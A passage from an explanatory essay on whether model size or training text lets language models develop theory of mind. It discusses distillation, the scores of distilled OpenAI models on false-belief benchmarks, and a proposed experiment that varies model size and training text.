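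Larger AI models add to the problem. Language models wrote the stories in OpenToM. Oh and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write example rules, which they used to prepare the small models for reinforcement learning. Even without this preparation, their method beat free-form reasoning. Developers also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns to copy a larger one's output.

Training a small model to copy a larger one does not seem to transfer all of the larger model's abilities. De Haan and colleagues class OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini as distilled models. In the results they reprint, both scored at least 95% on BigToM, a test with simple stories. On FANToM, where a model gets credit only if it answers every question about a conversation correctly, o1-mini scored 9% and o3-mini at most 2%, compared with 44% for o1-preview. OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, so the gap could come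 from size, the copying or something else in their training.

### An experiment that varies both

In experiments so far, training on a few thousand questions can change a small model's score far more than making the model several times larger. The experiments do not show that any of these models has a general theory of mind, or that a larger model would acquire one from the same training.

To separate the two influences, researchers would have to train models of several sizes from scratch, say 100 million, one billion and ten billion parameters. Every model would process the same amount of text, written before language models existed. For half of the models at each size, the researchers would replace passages about what people think, know or wrongly believe with other text. This would put those models roughly in the position of late-signing deaf children, though no filter would catch everything.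 All the models would then practise on the same theory-of-mind questions, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by reinforcement learning, because Oh's smallest models improved with only one of these methods.

The final test should use new stories by human writers. Each false-belief story would need two matching versions, one in which the character knows the truth and one in which the character can see the object. If the larger models passed and the smallest failed regardless of training, size would probably be the limit. If models of the same size passed or failed depending on the text they were trained on, the training text would matter more than size.

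Even then, the models that passed would have learned from human writing. To find out how large a system must be to develop theory of mind without that help, researchers would have to put networks of different sizes in a simulated world with no human text, as Mitri and colleagues did with their robots. That world would need hidden food and rivals whose view of the food varied, so that networks that tracked what a rival had seen would do better than those following a fixed rule.
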